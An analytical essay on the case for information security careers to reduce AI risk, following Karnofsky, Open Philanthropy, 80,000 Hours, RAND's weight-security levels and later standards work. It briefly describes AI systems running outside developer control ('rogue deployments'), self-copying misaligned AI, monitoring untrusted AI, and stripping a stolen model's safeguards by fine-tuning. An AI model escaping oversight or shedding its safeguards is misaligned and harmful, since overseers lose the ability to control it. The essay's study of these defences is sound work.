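# Holden Karnofsky on information security as a career for reducing AI risk

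## The first call for security specialists, 2018 to 2021

Information security is the work of keeping unauthorised people and programs from reading, altering or disabling information and the systems that hold it. Banks, hospitals and armies employ people to do it. Since 2019, some writers and funders worried about catastrophes from artificial intelligence have also recommended it as a career for people who want to make them less likely. One of them is Holden Karnofsky, an American who spent years running philanthropic organisations and now works at the AI company Anthropic. In 2023 he suggested that one more good person in AI security might help as much as one more in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

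Much of the case concerns the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Producing them takes massive datasets, a great deal of computing power and a large investment, while copying them takes almost nothing by comparison. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which can be copied exactly, so a thief with a copy and the hardware to run it has the same model as the developer. The developer may not notice the theft, because its own files stay where they were.

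The thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines, where it can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. RAND researcher Sella Nevo said that this monitoring stops mattering once somebody else runs the model independently, in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A stolen model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model to change how it behaves. There is good evidence for this from models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, notes that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get round the safeguards by fine-tuning. A stolen model is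 technically in the same position as a published one, except that fewer people have it. It is less clear how long a stolen model stays worth having, since newer models soon overtake it. Nevo said this depends on what the attacker wants it for.

RAND considers attackers ranging in capability from opportunistic criminals, often after money, to highly resourced nation-state operations, and identifies 38 distinct routes of attack. People in this field use "state actor" to mean an attacker at the top of that range, which is a government or a group it backs that can run well-funded hacking and espionage.

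Karnofsky came to the subject as a funder. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. *Holden Karnofsky*, a biographical page from METR, an AI evaluation group he once advised, describes Open Philanthropy as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), he announced that he would step away from 8 March 2023 to explore working on AI safety directly. As Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable.

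As that headline indicates, he is married to Anthropic's president, who by October 2026 also chaired its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). METR discloses that through her he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are relevant when he recommends that talented people protect AI companies' most valuable property, though others made that recommendation before him.

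### The 2019 post

In June 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, two staff members of the funder Open Philanthropy, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. They wrote from their experience at Open Philanthropy but stated that the post did not represent its official position. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, and the two risks they had in mind were advanced AI and engineered disease.

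On AI, they started from a prediction. As the technology improves, leading projects will attract increasingly sophisticated attacks from states and others who want to steal it. Without a highly skilled team to stop them, such attacks raise the odds that the first people to deploy a very powerful system will be malicious or incautious ones who got it by theft. All the care the original developer took then counts for little, because somebody else decides when and how to use the result. (The argument assumes, of course, that the thief is less careful than the victim. Good security protects a reckless developer just as well.)

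Zabel and Muehlhauser also expected attacks to make any competition between AI projects more intense and less stable, pushing developers to deploy systems before they had done enough alignment research or testing. They added in a footnote that even a project too far ahead to worry about rivals catching up would probably be more willing to invest in long safety checks if its leaders were confident that nobody would steal the technology in the meantime.

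Suppose a developer is a year ahead and would like to spend six months on testing. If its weights are secure, it can do so and still be ahead. If a rival can copy the finished model in the second month, the lead is gone, the rival may deploy at once, and the developer has a reason to cut the testing short. Security lets a company test without losing its lead in this way, but the company might use the time to build its next model instead, a possibility that the footnote's "probably" allows for.

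The post offers no numbers or past cases for either argument. Zabel and Muehlhauser described their reasoning as a common view among people who had studied AI strategy for several years, though those people disagreed a lot about the details and about which risks were larger. The post is useful as a report of expert opinion in 2019, but the experts were a small group who often talked to one another.

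AI companies could hire ordinary security professionals, so the post argues that someone worried about catastrophe does good on a security team to the extent that they are better than whoever would otherwise have the job, or understand the particular dangers of AI better. Such a person might concentrate more on resisting states, for instance. They might also influence the project more broadly by adding to the demand inside it for work on accidents as well as misuse. The post also identified some openings in research, including cryptography that would let rival projects or governments prove things to each other, such as how they were using their computing power, without revealing everything.

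The biosecurity argument is that a researcher looking for gaps in the world's defences against a pathogen produces a list that is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Zabel and Muehlhauser believed that some states probably still ran bioweapons programmes and that states were the most likely source of sophisticated hacking. Worry about leaks was already limiting what Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded could study.

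### A search that failed

The authors also wrote because Open Philanthropy had not found a full-time security expert in the sixteen months since it began a preliminary search in February 2018. The expert was to work out which protective measures were feasible, help grantees put them in place, and build up a field of specialists concerned with catastrophic risk.

Zabel and Muehlhauser gave several reasons. Senior security professionals kept telling them that it was a "seller's market". A strong candidate could choose among jobs running large teams on interesting problems, with six- or seven-figure salaries. The post at Open Philanthropy carried less prestige than one at a big technology company and matched no standard job title. Open Philanthropy knew too little about the field to judge applicants well, and it was wary of anyone who would learn exactly where its grantees' systems were weak.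 It also feared that grantees would feel unable to refuse an expert sent by their funder.

About half of that list is specific to Open Philanthropy. An AI company hiring a head of security offers a recognised job and has no grantees to pressure. The failed search is therefore rather weak evidence of a general shortage, and one commenter under the post made a similar point. The commenter had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it hard, but "within the normal limits of how challenging hiring always is". Somebody who could encrypt a company's cloud servers was available, perhaps for upwards of $200 an hour.

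One of the authors replied that they needed a different sort of person, closer to a security officer, who would think through unfamiliar threat models (accounts of who might attack, with what means and for what), quite possibly involving a state. This person would then design partly custom systems to match, weigh their security against the inconvenience to users, and train the staff. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, who had not met its needs so far. Another reply under the post added that experienced experts had seldom adapted readily to the unusual threats that AI and biosecurity present. Open Philanthropy could hire technicians, then, but could not find people with a certain kind of judgement. This narrows the original claim a good deal, and I think makes it more believable.

 

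Another commenter, who had also once tried to hire a security officer, thought it was worth getting people to try the career but suspected that many would struggle to become good at it. People who work in security seemed to this commenter to think in a distinctive way, and it was plausibly much harder to learn security by pursuing a career in it than to learn machine learning that way. The commenter thought it might therefore also be worth persuading established specialists to care about catastrophic risk, but many of the specialists the commenter knew had already heard the case for worrying about it and thought it was wrong.

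### How many people, and how to train them

Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was room in 2019 for about 3 to 15 security specialists in roles focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

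These are small numbers for a career recommendation. When a reader asked about arguments against the path, one author recalled that the main worry in earlier conversations had been how many high-impact jobs there would be. The author conceded that there would probably be fewer than in AI policy. But few people were focused on catastrophic risk, and only a fraction of them would suit security work, so even if many of those went into it, they might not fill the need. Anyone who trained and then found no such job would still have a well-paid profession.

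The advice was very tentative. Zabel and Muehlhauser said they had not looked much into how best to pursue the path, expected the training to be very challenging, and did not know how many people who tried would succeed. They had in mind people with a technical background who could learn the field fairly quickly and tolerate long periods of confidential work. They suggested that readers switch only if they could accept the risk of not finding a relevant job within a couple of years. Their best guess for training was a top industry team, such as Google's, or "maybe" a government agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ, which both specialise in electronic intelligence.

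A commenter who had run security at a start-up objected to the government option. The commenter thought senior posts in the intelligence agencies might be excellent preparation, but that a beginner would probably have less freedom in choosing problems and worse mentors than at a good company. The commenter cared more about experience of real attacks, practice in breaking into systems, and time spent getting non-technical colleagues to adopt safer habits, and suggested looking for these at specialist security firms. One of the authors largely agreed, and said this was why the post had a "maybe" in it, but added that someone with a high clearance might learn classified information about repelling state hackers. That could make some dull early years worthwhile for a person who expects to defend AI weights against a state, but an outsider can't check how much there is to learn.

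One reader soon commented that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, due to start the following Tuesday. In June 2020, 80,000 Hours listed information security among options that might be as promising for many people as its top recommendations, but said it had not investigated enough to be sure.

### Karnofsky's list of aptitudes

Karnofsky first gave the idea more than a brief mention in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, published on 4 June 2021, where he wrote a few paragraphs about it. Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to how the far future turns out. He proposed that they think less about landing a particular job and more about building an "aptitude", a set of skills that can be developed in many workplaces and carried from one cause to another. Information security is the eighth of the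 nine aptitudes he described, between software engineering and academia. He remarked that it was so specific that the difference between an aptitude and an ordinary career path hardly applied.

Karnofsky divided the work into research on possible attacks and defences, and the more practical work of helping a company decide what it needs to protect and protect it effectively. For reasons to do this work, he quoted Zabel and Muehlhauser and added, "I broadly agree with these points." Where he named people who exemplified each aptitude, he wrote that, as far as he knew, not many effective altruists had advanced careers in security. He thought almost any security job would build the skill, and guessed that the best ones were at Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Facebook and especially Google.

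By 2021 Karnofsky had endorsed the case for security work without developing it. He declined to rank the nine aptitudes, so security got no priority over the other eight. He argued that how good a person is at a job mostly matters more than which of these jobs it is, and that any guesses of his about the differences between them would be "pretty wild". On this view, someone choosing between security engineering and alignment research would usually do more good in the one they were much better at. He closed by discouraging readers from making a radically different choice because of anyone's advice, including his own.

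One reader later commented that the post had probably harmed them by making it seem reasonable to carry on much as before while building general skills. The reader thought it would have been better to ask what the future needs and then learn to supply it. The 2019 post started with security work that somebody had to do and sought people who could do it, whereas Karnofsky started with the person and asked what they might become excellent at. His approach protects people from a miserable career in a field that doesn't suit them, but it gives them little reason to choose security in particular.

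He discussed the post that year in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Open Philanthropy was the careers advisers' largest funder. Karnofsky talked through management, research and communication as examples of aptitudes. The host, Rob Wiblin, brought up information security while listing the remaining aptitudes, describing it as "helping people keep secrets". Karnofsky replied with a remark about aptitudes in general and moved on to careers in government.

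## Karnofsky's own case, 2022 to 2024

Karnofsky began arguing for security in his own words at the end of 2022, on his blog, Cold Takes. He was writing mostly about misalignment, the possibility that an AI system ends up with aims its developers never intended. He discussed security as part of the larger question of what a developer should do when it is about to build an extremely powerful system.

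### Why careful developers would need a lead

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Karnofsky described a dilemma for AI developers. Rushing may cause a global catastrophe, because a system can behave well in every test and still have dangerous aims, but if a developer waits, somebody less careful may go first. He divided the companies and governments that might build powerful AI into cautious ones, which take misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones, which don't. He hoped the cautious ones would together be strong enough to "contain" the others, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic harm. The cautious ones would probably need powerful AI to do this, so he did not want them to stop developing it.

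A lead would also give them time for research. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky said he pictured months or perhaps years between AI of nearly human ability and AI that advances science very fast. In that time, a careful developer could have huge numbers of copies of its system work on alignment, and a few months of this might equal thousands of years of human research. He hated a lot about this idea because it leaves the problem until "the world is totally crazy", but he thought it could work.

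If the incautious group steals the cautious group's best system, the cautious group loses its lead. The incautious group can also fine-tune away the system's safeguards, or as Karnofsky put it, "they can train that right out". He doubted that ordinary business incentives would prevent such theft, because a company can do well commercially with defences that would not stop a determined state.

Karnofsky concluded that the theft of AI models makes nearly every risk from AI worse. A careless thief could retrain a stolen model in a way that leaves it misaligned, or use it to develop new weapons. But theft could reduce at least one risk he worried about, that AI would give far too much power to whoever was ahead, because it spreads that power around. He also feared that AI might spread too widely before anyone understood the dangers, but he did not weigh these two fears against each other when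 he talked about security.

### One more good person

In 2021 Karnofsky had listed security among nine aptitudes and declined to rank them. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, posted in February 2023, he put it second in a list of eight kinds of work, after research and engineering on AI safety, and complained that people worried about AI gave it too little attention. His strongest claim was "It's plausible to me that security is as important as alignment right now", by which he meant "in terms of how much one more good person working it will help".

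This is a claim about the margin, meaning the effect of the next person to join. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people work on alignment and 10 on protecting AI from state hackers. Even if alignment is a much bigger problem, the eleventh security specialist might do as much good as the 301st alignment researcher, because more of the obvious security work is still undone. The claim could stop being true if enough people acted on it, and Karnofsky called it only plausible. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) repeated his podcast remarks under a much stronger heading, which said that security "could be the issue on which the future of humanity pivots".

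On the podcast, he still ranked misalignment as the largest risk, calling it "the number one thing", though not the only one. He said he would work on AI full time even if he knew it would always do what its operators wanted, because the operators might include a head of state with terrible values. Better security makes it harder for such a person to steal a powerful model, whereas alignment research might only make the stolen model more obedient. Someone can therefore consider misalignment the largest risk and still want the next recruit to go into security.

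Karnofsky gave several reasons for thinking that a recruit would be useful. AI companies had trouble finding good security staff, especially people who could balance protection against the practical needs of the business. The weights were also an unusual thing to guard. They are software, which is much harder to keep hold of than uranium, yet a state might go to almost any length to get them. He wanted people to start experimenting with defences early. And he thought security an easier path than alignment, because a newcomer can learn from the many people who do security work outside AI. (A commenter under the 2019 post had thought it plausibly much harder to learn than machine learning. Karnofsky, who told podcast listeners that he was "not an expert at all", was talking about the supply of mentors, which is a slightly different matter.)

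He regretted that all this had come so late. Part of him thought that the effective altruism community had "kind of screwed up by not emphasising security more". He imagined a world in which its members had spent ten years "screaming about the AI security problem" and now filled the security teams at the top AI companies, while only a few people worked on alignment. He wasn't sure whether that world would be better or worse than the real one, but he thought a more even split would probably have been better than either.

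### What security cannot do alone

In June 2023, Karnofsky posted *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which covered four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring for AI developers, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and security. He called it a playbook rather than a plan because he thought that the world had some chance of avoiding disaster anyway, and that each kind of work could improve the odds even if people neglected the rest.

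For each one, he considered what a little progress would achieve, and whether a great success could put the world in a very good position even if the other three went badly. He thought a little progress in security would be valuable, and that a small handful of very effective people could make a large difference and probably make theft at least "difficult and unreliable" for a state. But he admitted that the idea of a great success "doesn't apply so much here". The one exception he could think of, which he called somewhat far-fetched, was a computing environment secure enough to hold even a misaligned AI considerably more capable than humans.

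This admission follows from the rest of his argument. Even if security prevented all theft, the developer's own model might be misaligned, and the developer might have bad intentions. Alignment research could in principle produce a cheap method that works on systems of any ability and that other developers could adopt. Security mostly preserves the benefit of other people's good work, so it is worth little without that work.

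### Five objections

Karnofsky said the biggest objection he heard was that alignment is a strange new problem that may need unusual people, while security is an established industry, so AI companies can simply hire the best people in it. He replied that security hiring was a nightmare. When Open Philanthropy was looking for someone, he asked a security professional to keep an eye out for candidates, and the person laughed. The professional told him that everyone asked for that, and that the good people already had exciting, highly paid jobs "where they barely have to do any work".

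It is a good story, but it comes from a funder whose search had failed partly for reasons particular to it. Karnofsky also accepted that AI companies might one day be able to hire all the best people, although he thought this was a long way off. His better reply was that a company cannot add security at the last moment, because it has to build its culture and operations around security years in advance. That is a convincing reason for companies to hire early, but a weaker reason for them to hire people who worry about AI catastrophe. His main argument for hiring those people was that they would care about the right problems and might gain influence inside the company.

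Wiblin, the podcast's host, agreed with Karnofsky but tried to argue the other side. He supposed that the greatest computer security effort in history might only raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which would be "peanuts" to China. Karnofsky answered that thieves face other obstacles besides money. If a theft is really hard, they may fail several times, and by the time they succeed the developer may be so far ahead that it doesn't matter. They also have to consider the risk of being caught, and governments that policed dangerous AI could punish theft too. In the playbook he added that, to get the full benefit of a stolen model, thieves would probably need the software and working practices the developer had built around it as well as the weights.

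This reply mostly succeeds. It shows that making theft expensive and uncertain is better than leaving it easy, and a billion-dollar cost would also keep out criminals and most governments. The threat of punishment is the weak part, because it requires states that can identify the thief and are willing to act, and a monitoring system that did not exist. A former member of Anthropic's security team similarly argued that the weights can be protected, saying in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the companies are "not yet there" but can solve the problem with some work.

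If nobody can secure the models, Wiblin continued, perhaps the only safe course is not to train them. Karnofsky thought this wasn't much of a plan "unless we get everyone in the world to agree with that forever". His objection shows that one company can't make the world safe by abstaining permanently, but it doesn't answer the case for waiting until a model can be protected. While a careful company waits, thieves can't steal the model from it and must build their own. Karnofsky's own playbook contains a similar rule. As an example of a standard, he imagined companies agreeing that if an AI could survive and copy itself unaided, they would not deploy it or build much larger ones without strong evidence that it was aligned and that outside testers could not break in.

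Wiblin also suggested moving the whole training process inside the NSA building. Karnofsky answered that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can be too with a lot of effort, and that it would need a great many security people to work out what the agency does differently and adapt it. He is right about the need for people, but the comparison is doubtful, because the NSA does not sell the public access to what it protects and can vet its staff far more intrusively than a company can. A few minutes later Karnofsky came close to Wiblin's idea when he said governments should arguably require developers to treat all AI models as top-secret information, on networks cut off from the outside world.

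The last objection was that better security might only provide false comfort. Karnofsky thought that "a zillion great security people" warning that a model was unsafe would leave everyone less comfortable than in 2023, when there was "a lot of confusion" about how hard the models were to protect. He is probably right about anyone who hears the warnings. But security staff can seldom discuss weaknesses in public, so outsiders might learn only that the company had hired many security staff.

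### What a delay is worth

Much of this rests on Karnofsky's claim that even a few months' delay can matter a great deal. METR's measurements of AI models' "time horizons" give a rough illustration. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that it completes half the time. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon work wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled roughly every three and a half months.

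Suppose a developer finishes a model with a horizon of 10 hours, and good security delays its theft by six months. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 1.67 times during the delay, and the developer's newest model will have a horizon of about 32 hours, roughly 3.2 times that of the stolen one. On the older trend of one doubling every six to seven months, the newest model's horizon would be only 1.8 to 2 times as long. By this measure, the same delay leaves a stolen model further behind when AI is improving faster.

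The illustration assumes that the thief steals the old model. A spy who has spent six months getting into the network may well steal the newest one instead, which would close the gap at once. Even then, the developer would have had six months in which the spy had neither model.

It would also be wrong to call the developer 3.2 times as powerful. The same researcher warned against such readings in the note for METR. The tasks are mostly in software and research, and horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, partly because some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The measurements are also imprecise. The note gives one model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The growth rate is more certain.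 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Power also depends on how many copies of a model someone can run, so a thief with few chips might do little with an excellent model. For some dangers, the gap between an old model and a better one hardly matters. If the old model can already help someone make a biological weapon, the existence of a better one doesn't make it less dangerous.

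### Who is ahead, and whether they should be

The case assumes that cautious developers are ahead and deserve to be. Karnofsky said he wanted "the people with good values controlling more of the more powerful AI systems". But, as with the 2019 argument, security protects a reckless or power-hungry developer just as well. Securing a mediocre developer still makes sense if the likely thieves are worse, which may well be true of some states, but somebody has to judge that for particular companies and governments.

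Karnofsky knew the judgement was hard. In the jobs post he expected people to be overconfident about whom they saw as the "good guys". In the playbook he wrote that AI companies could do almost unlimited harm, that their leaders could always find a reason to move fast now to do good later, and that he saw no failsafe way of deciding how far to trust them. He still thought the prevailing opinion about which companies were better was worth something. He also disclosed his ties to AI companies through his wife, and told podcast listeners not to trust him if he recommended a company. Those disclosures and warnings are proper, but they leave readers to settle the most important premise of the argument themselves.

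He also assumed that the weights are the main thing worth stealing. In a footnote to the minefield post, he had suggested that the code for training a model might be fairly simple and not very valuable on its own. By 2026, Anthropic, at least, was guarding much more than weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company has commercial reasons to be secretive, so this doesn't prove that the information was dangerous. But if research methods can speed up a rival, then a spy or a departing employee can shrink a careful developer's lead without copying any weights, and defences built around the weights will not prevent it.

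### Licences, and the jobs list of 2024

Karnofsky thought the market would not supply enough security, so he was interested in having governments require it. Asked on the podcast what governments should do, he said his top two ideas were licensing very large training runs and tightening existing policies such as export controls. He compared training a leading model to developing a drug, since both are slow, expensive and high-stakes. At first, a developer might only have to tell the government what it was doing. Once good tests existed, it might have to show that its systems were not dangerous to keep its licence.

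Karnofsky said that if he could attach one requirement to a licence from the start, it would be about information security, with at least a minimum standard for anyone training the most advanced models. He had pointed out that voluntary standards may slow down careful companies while careless ones overtake them. A licence would help with this because it binds both, at least within one country. He was not confident about the details, and he was more pessimistic than many effective altruists about governments acting soon.

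Security is much less prominent in Karnofsky's *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, posted in January 2024. The post has no separate category for security, and the only security jobs it lists are "cybersecurity roles" at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. Its entry for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic instead mentions alignment research and work on the companies' own safety policies. The post discusses security mainly as something that standards would require. For example, if tests showed that a model could help develop biological weapons, its developer would have to keep it secure enough to stop would-be terrorists from getting round the restrictions on its use.

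This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. He was listing jobs for people without much knowledge of AI risk, mostly at organisations with at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board, and he said the list was far from exhaustive. He had also spent the previous year working on standards, which he now described as central.

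## How advisers, funders and researchers took it up

Other people had been making a similar case for a while before Karnofsky argued for security careers in his jobs post of February 2023. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who studied AI governance, took up Zabel and Muehlhauser's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022. They thought protecting advanced AI from states would take an extraordinary effort, because an attacker could get in through so many parts of a modern AI system, from researchers' laptops to rented cloud servers. They weren't sure it was possible, but they thought it was worth finding out.

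Next, Jarrah Bloomfield, with help from Ladish, wrote a review of information security careers for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. The review appeared on the forum on 16 January 2023, a few weeks before Karnofsky's jobs post, which links to it. In April, 80,000 Hours added information security to its priority paths, the careers it most recommends. Karnofsky's podcast interview came out later that year.

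Karnofsky's 2023 arguments therefore can't have started any of this, although he had endorsed the idea in 2021 and may have encouraged it privately. He mostly added a stronger claim and a well-known name. When 80,000 Hours compiled 15 expert views on security in 2025, it put his remarks first.

The advisers and Open Philanthropy, their largest funder, did not form their views independently. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with the advisers' staff, and the two organisations shared the answers to a form for readers who wanted to enter the field. The advisers' endorsement therefore adds rather little independent support to the funder's.

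### What the advisers recommended

Bloomfield's review opens with the email that let Russian hackers into the account of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman in 2016. The chairman was suspicious of it, but a campaign aide wrote back that it was "legitimate". The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The story shows how much can depend on one person in a security job. It less clearly shows a need for altruistic recruits, since they could make the same mistake.

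The review calls security a fairly safe way to try to do good, because preventing attacks tends to help even if the victim isn't an admirable organisation. When hackers steal a company's customer data, for instance, the customers suffer most. This argument is stronger for a bank or a hospital than for a reckless AI company.

A reader asked in the comments under the review why organisations working on AI safety couldn't hire ordinary security professionals and explain their unusual worries. The reply described a company with altruistic aims that had tried this. The company had explained its motives to its contractors, and sales were not among those motives, but the contractors still wrote security policies telling staff not to be the reason it lost a sale. The reply added that many security professionals explicitly do not try to defend against states. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it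 answers the question more specifically than Open Philanthropy's failed search does, and it supports the view that judgement was scarcer than technical skill.

80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reported that people at key organisations, particularly AI companies, often called these jobs very important but hard to fill. It also cited a US government projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. That figure covers the whole American economy, so it has little bearing on how much good a recruit would do.

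### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out in detail what an AI company should do to protect its weights, which neither Karnofsky nor the advisers had done. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in national security. They sorted 38 routes of attack into nine groups and found real cases of the vast majority. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable to take remote control of a device. Others involve bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired or an armed break-in. A company has to cover all nine groups, because even excellent encryption doesn't stop a bribed employee who has permission to read the files.

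The researchers then defined five kinds of attacker and, for each, a security level that should usually stop them.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password; records of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres |
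| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations, of which they can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of the handful of operations they care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in use for customers; eight independent layers |

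The hardware limit at SL4, for example, caps how fast data can leave the building. A model's answers are small, while the weights of a leading model run to terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief who controls all the software would still need more than 11 days to take a single terabyte, and somebody may notice in that time. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

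The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others believed no system could be much of an obstacle to a state's top-priority operation. This disagreement is awkward for Karnofsky's case, which is largely about states.

RAND also scored how feasible each attack is in a single operation, and warned that an attacker who makes many attempts is more likely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a state that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. This is consistent with Karnofsky's argument that thieves might fail several times before they got a model, but it also means that good security may only delay a patient attacker.

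RAND wrote that achieving the highest level, SL5, "is currently not possible." Some of the equipment needed did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND limited the study to theft of model weights, partly because weights are easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize.

### From a report to a standard

AI companies adopted RAND's vocabulary fairly quickly. Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that RAND's report had become a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a company can refer to RAND's security levels without having reached a high one. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The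 speaker stressed that companies do not publish this information. If the guess was right, most of them could not yet count on stopping a strong criminal group or a disloyal employee, let alone a state.

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top security level, SL5, into something a company can build. According to its own account, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people take part, among them decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and national security officials. They want American companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nobody can redesign a data centre in three months, so most of the preparation has to come earlier. The first version of the task force's standard therefore concentrates on slow work such as construction and hardware, to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force thinks that, without a special effort, companies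 will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, proposed a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

RAND has become more optimistic about at least one kind of facility. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models, and concludes that organisations can build them now with proven technology. Data would pass through devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that critical components behave as designed. This security would require limited outside connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An AI company that trains new models every few months and sells them to the public would find these restrictions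 much harder to work under, so the 2024 finding still seems to hold for most of what these companies do.

Government interest is also growing. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, held a workshop on AI data centre security. Talks covered the task force's SL5 work, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, a government centre that evaluates AI. NIST has since published a draft analysis on the subject. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces that draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The people who write official standards are now discussing RAND's levels, though the workshop does not commit the government to them.

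*Securing AI from exfiltration*, a 2026 summary of the field, reports two facts that limit what this work can achieve. First, security teams at AI companies want better protection but are trying not to slow development down, and the SL4 and SL5 measures slow it down the most. Second, anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models. Nobody needs to steal those, so security at an American company protects only what its models can do that the free ones can't.

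### Where the money came from

RAND's report says "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for it. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. That October, Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million on the same terms, according to its *RAND Corporation*. Muehlhauser, co-author of the 2019 post, recommended both gifts. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of them mention policy training, a centre for China studies and research funds, but not the Meselson Center, the part of RAND that produced the report.

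A 2026 job notice from Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, lists the Meselson Center among its past grants for AI security. The notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, says that the centre wrote the report but gives no amount or date for the grant, so it is unclear how much of the report the funder paid for. RAND also thanks Karnofsky and Heim for help with editing, reviewing or strategic thinking.

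The report therefore does not independently confirm that the funder had chosen the right cause. Its evidence about attacks is more independent, because most of the examples come from published accounts that anyone can check, and many of the interviewees worked in government or at AI companies.

The same notice lists grants to Heron, which helps build the field of AI security, and to three benchmarks, Cybench, CVEbench and BountyBench, which measure how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The benchmarks help people see how dangerous AI hacking is becoming, but they don't protect model weights. Chaver considers such tests relatively well funded and staffed, and leaves them off her list of priorities.

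Coefficient Giving was also advertising for a specialist to make grants in AI security, eight years after Open Philanthropy began the search that found nobody. The work had grown well beyond protecting model weights to include protecting research breakthroughs, training data and computing equipment, preventing sabotage, and verifying international agreements. The specialist would join Muehlhauser's team, which gave out over $140 million for AI governance and policy in 2025. The notice doesn't include a separate figure for security.

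### Chaver's shortlist and the 2019 forecast

Chaver set out to find which security problems matter most for very powerful AI and how many people work on each. She published the results after the funder's change of name in 2025, calling her investigation relatively shallow and the opinions her own. She picked out five neglected problems:

- Protecting the confidentiality and integrity of models, which means keeping attackers from obtaining them and from altering or sabotaging them.
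- Controlling who may use powerful models, so that a stolen or published one is harder to misuse.
- Verifying what a data centre's computing power is doing, for example to check that a country is keeping to a treaty.
- Getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts, by limiting their permissions and watching what they do.
- Preventing, detecting and responding to "rogue deployments", in which an AI system runs outside its developer's control.

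Guarding weights mostly preserves the benefits of other people's good work, but in the last two problems on Chaver's list, the AI itself may be the attacker. Security then offers some protection even if alignment research has failed. Chaver thinks the whole list matters most if nobody solves alignment before AI becomes dangerous.

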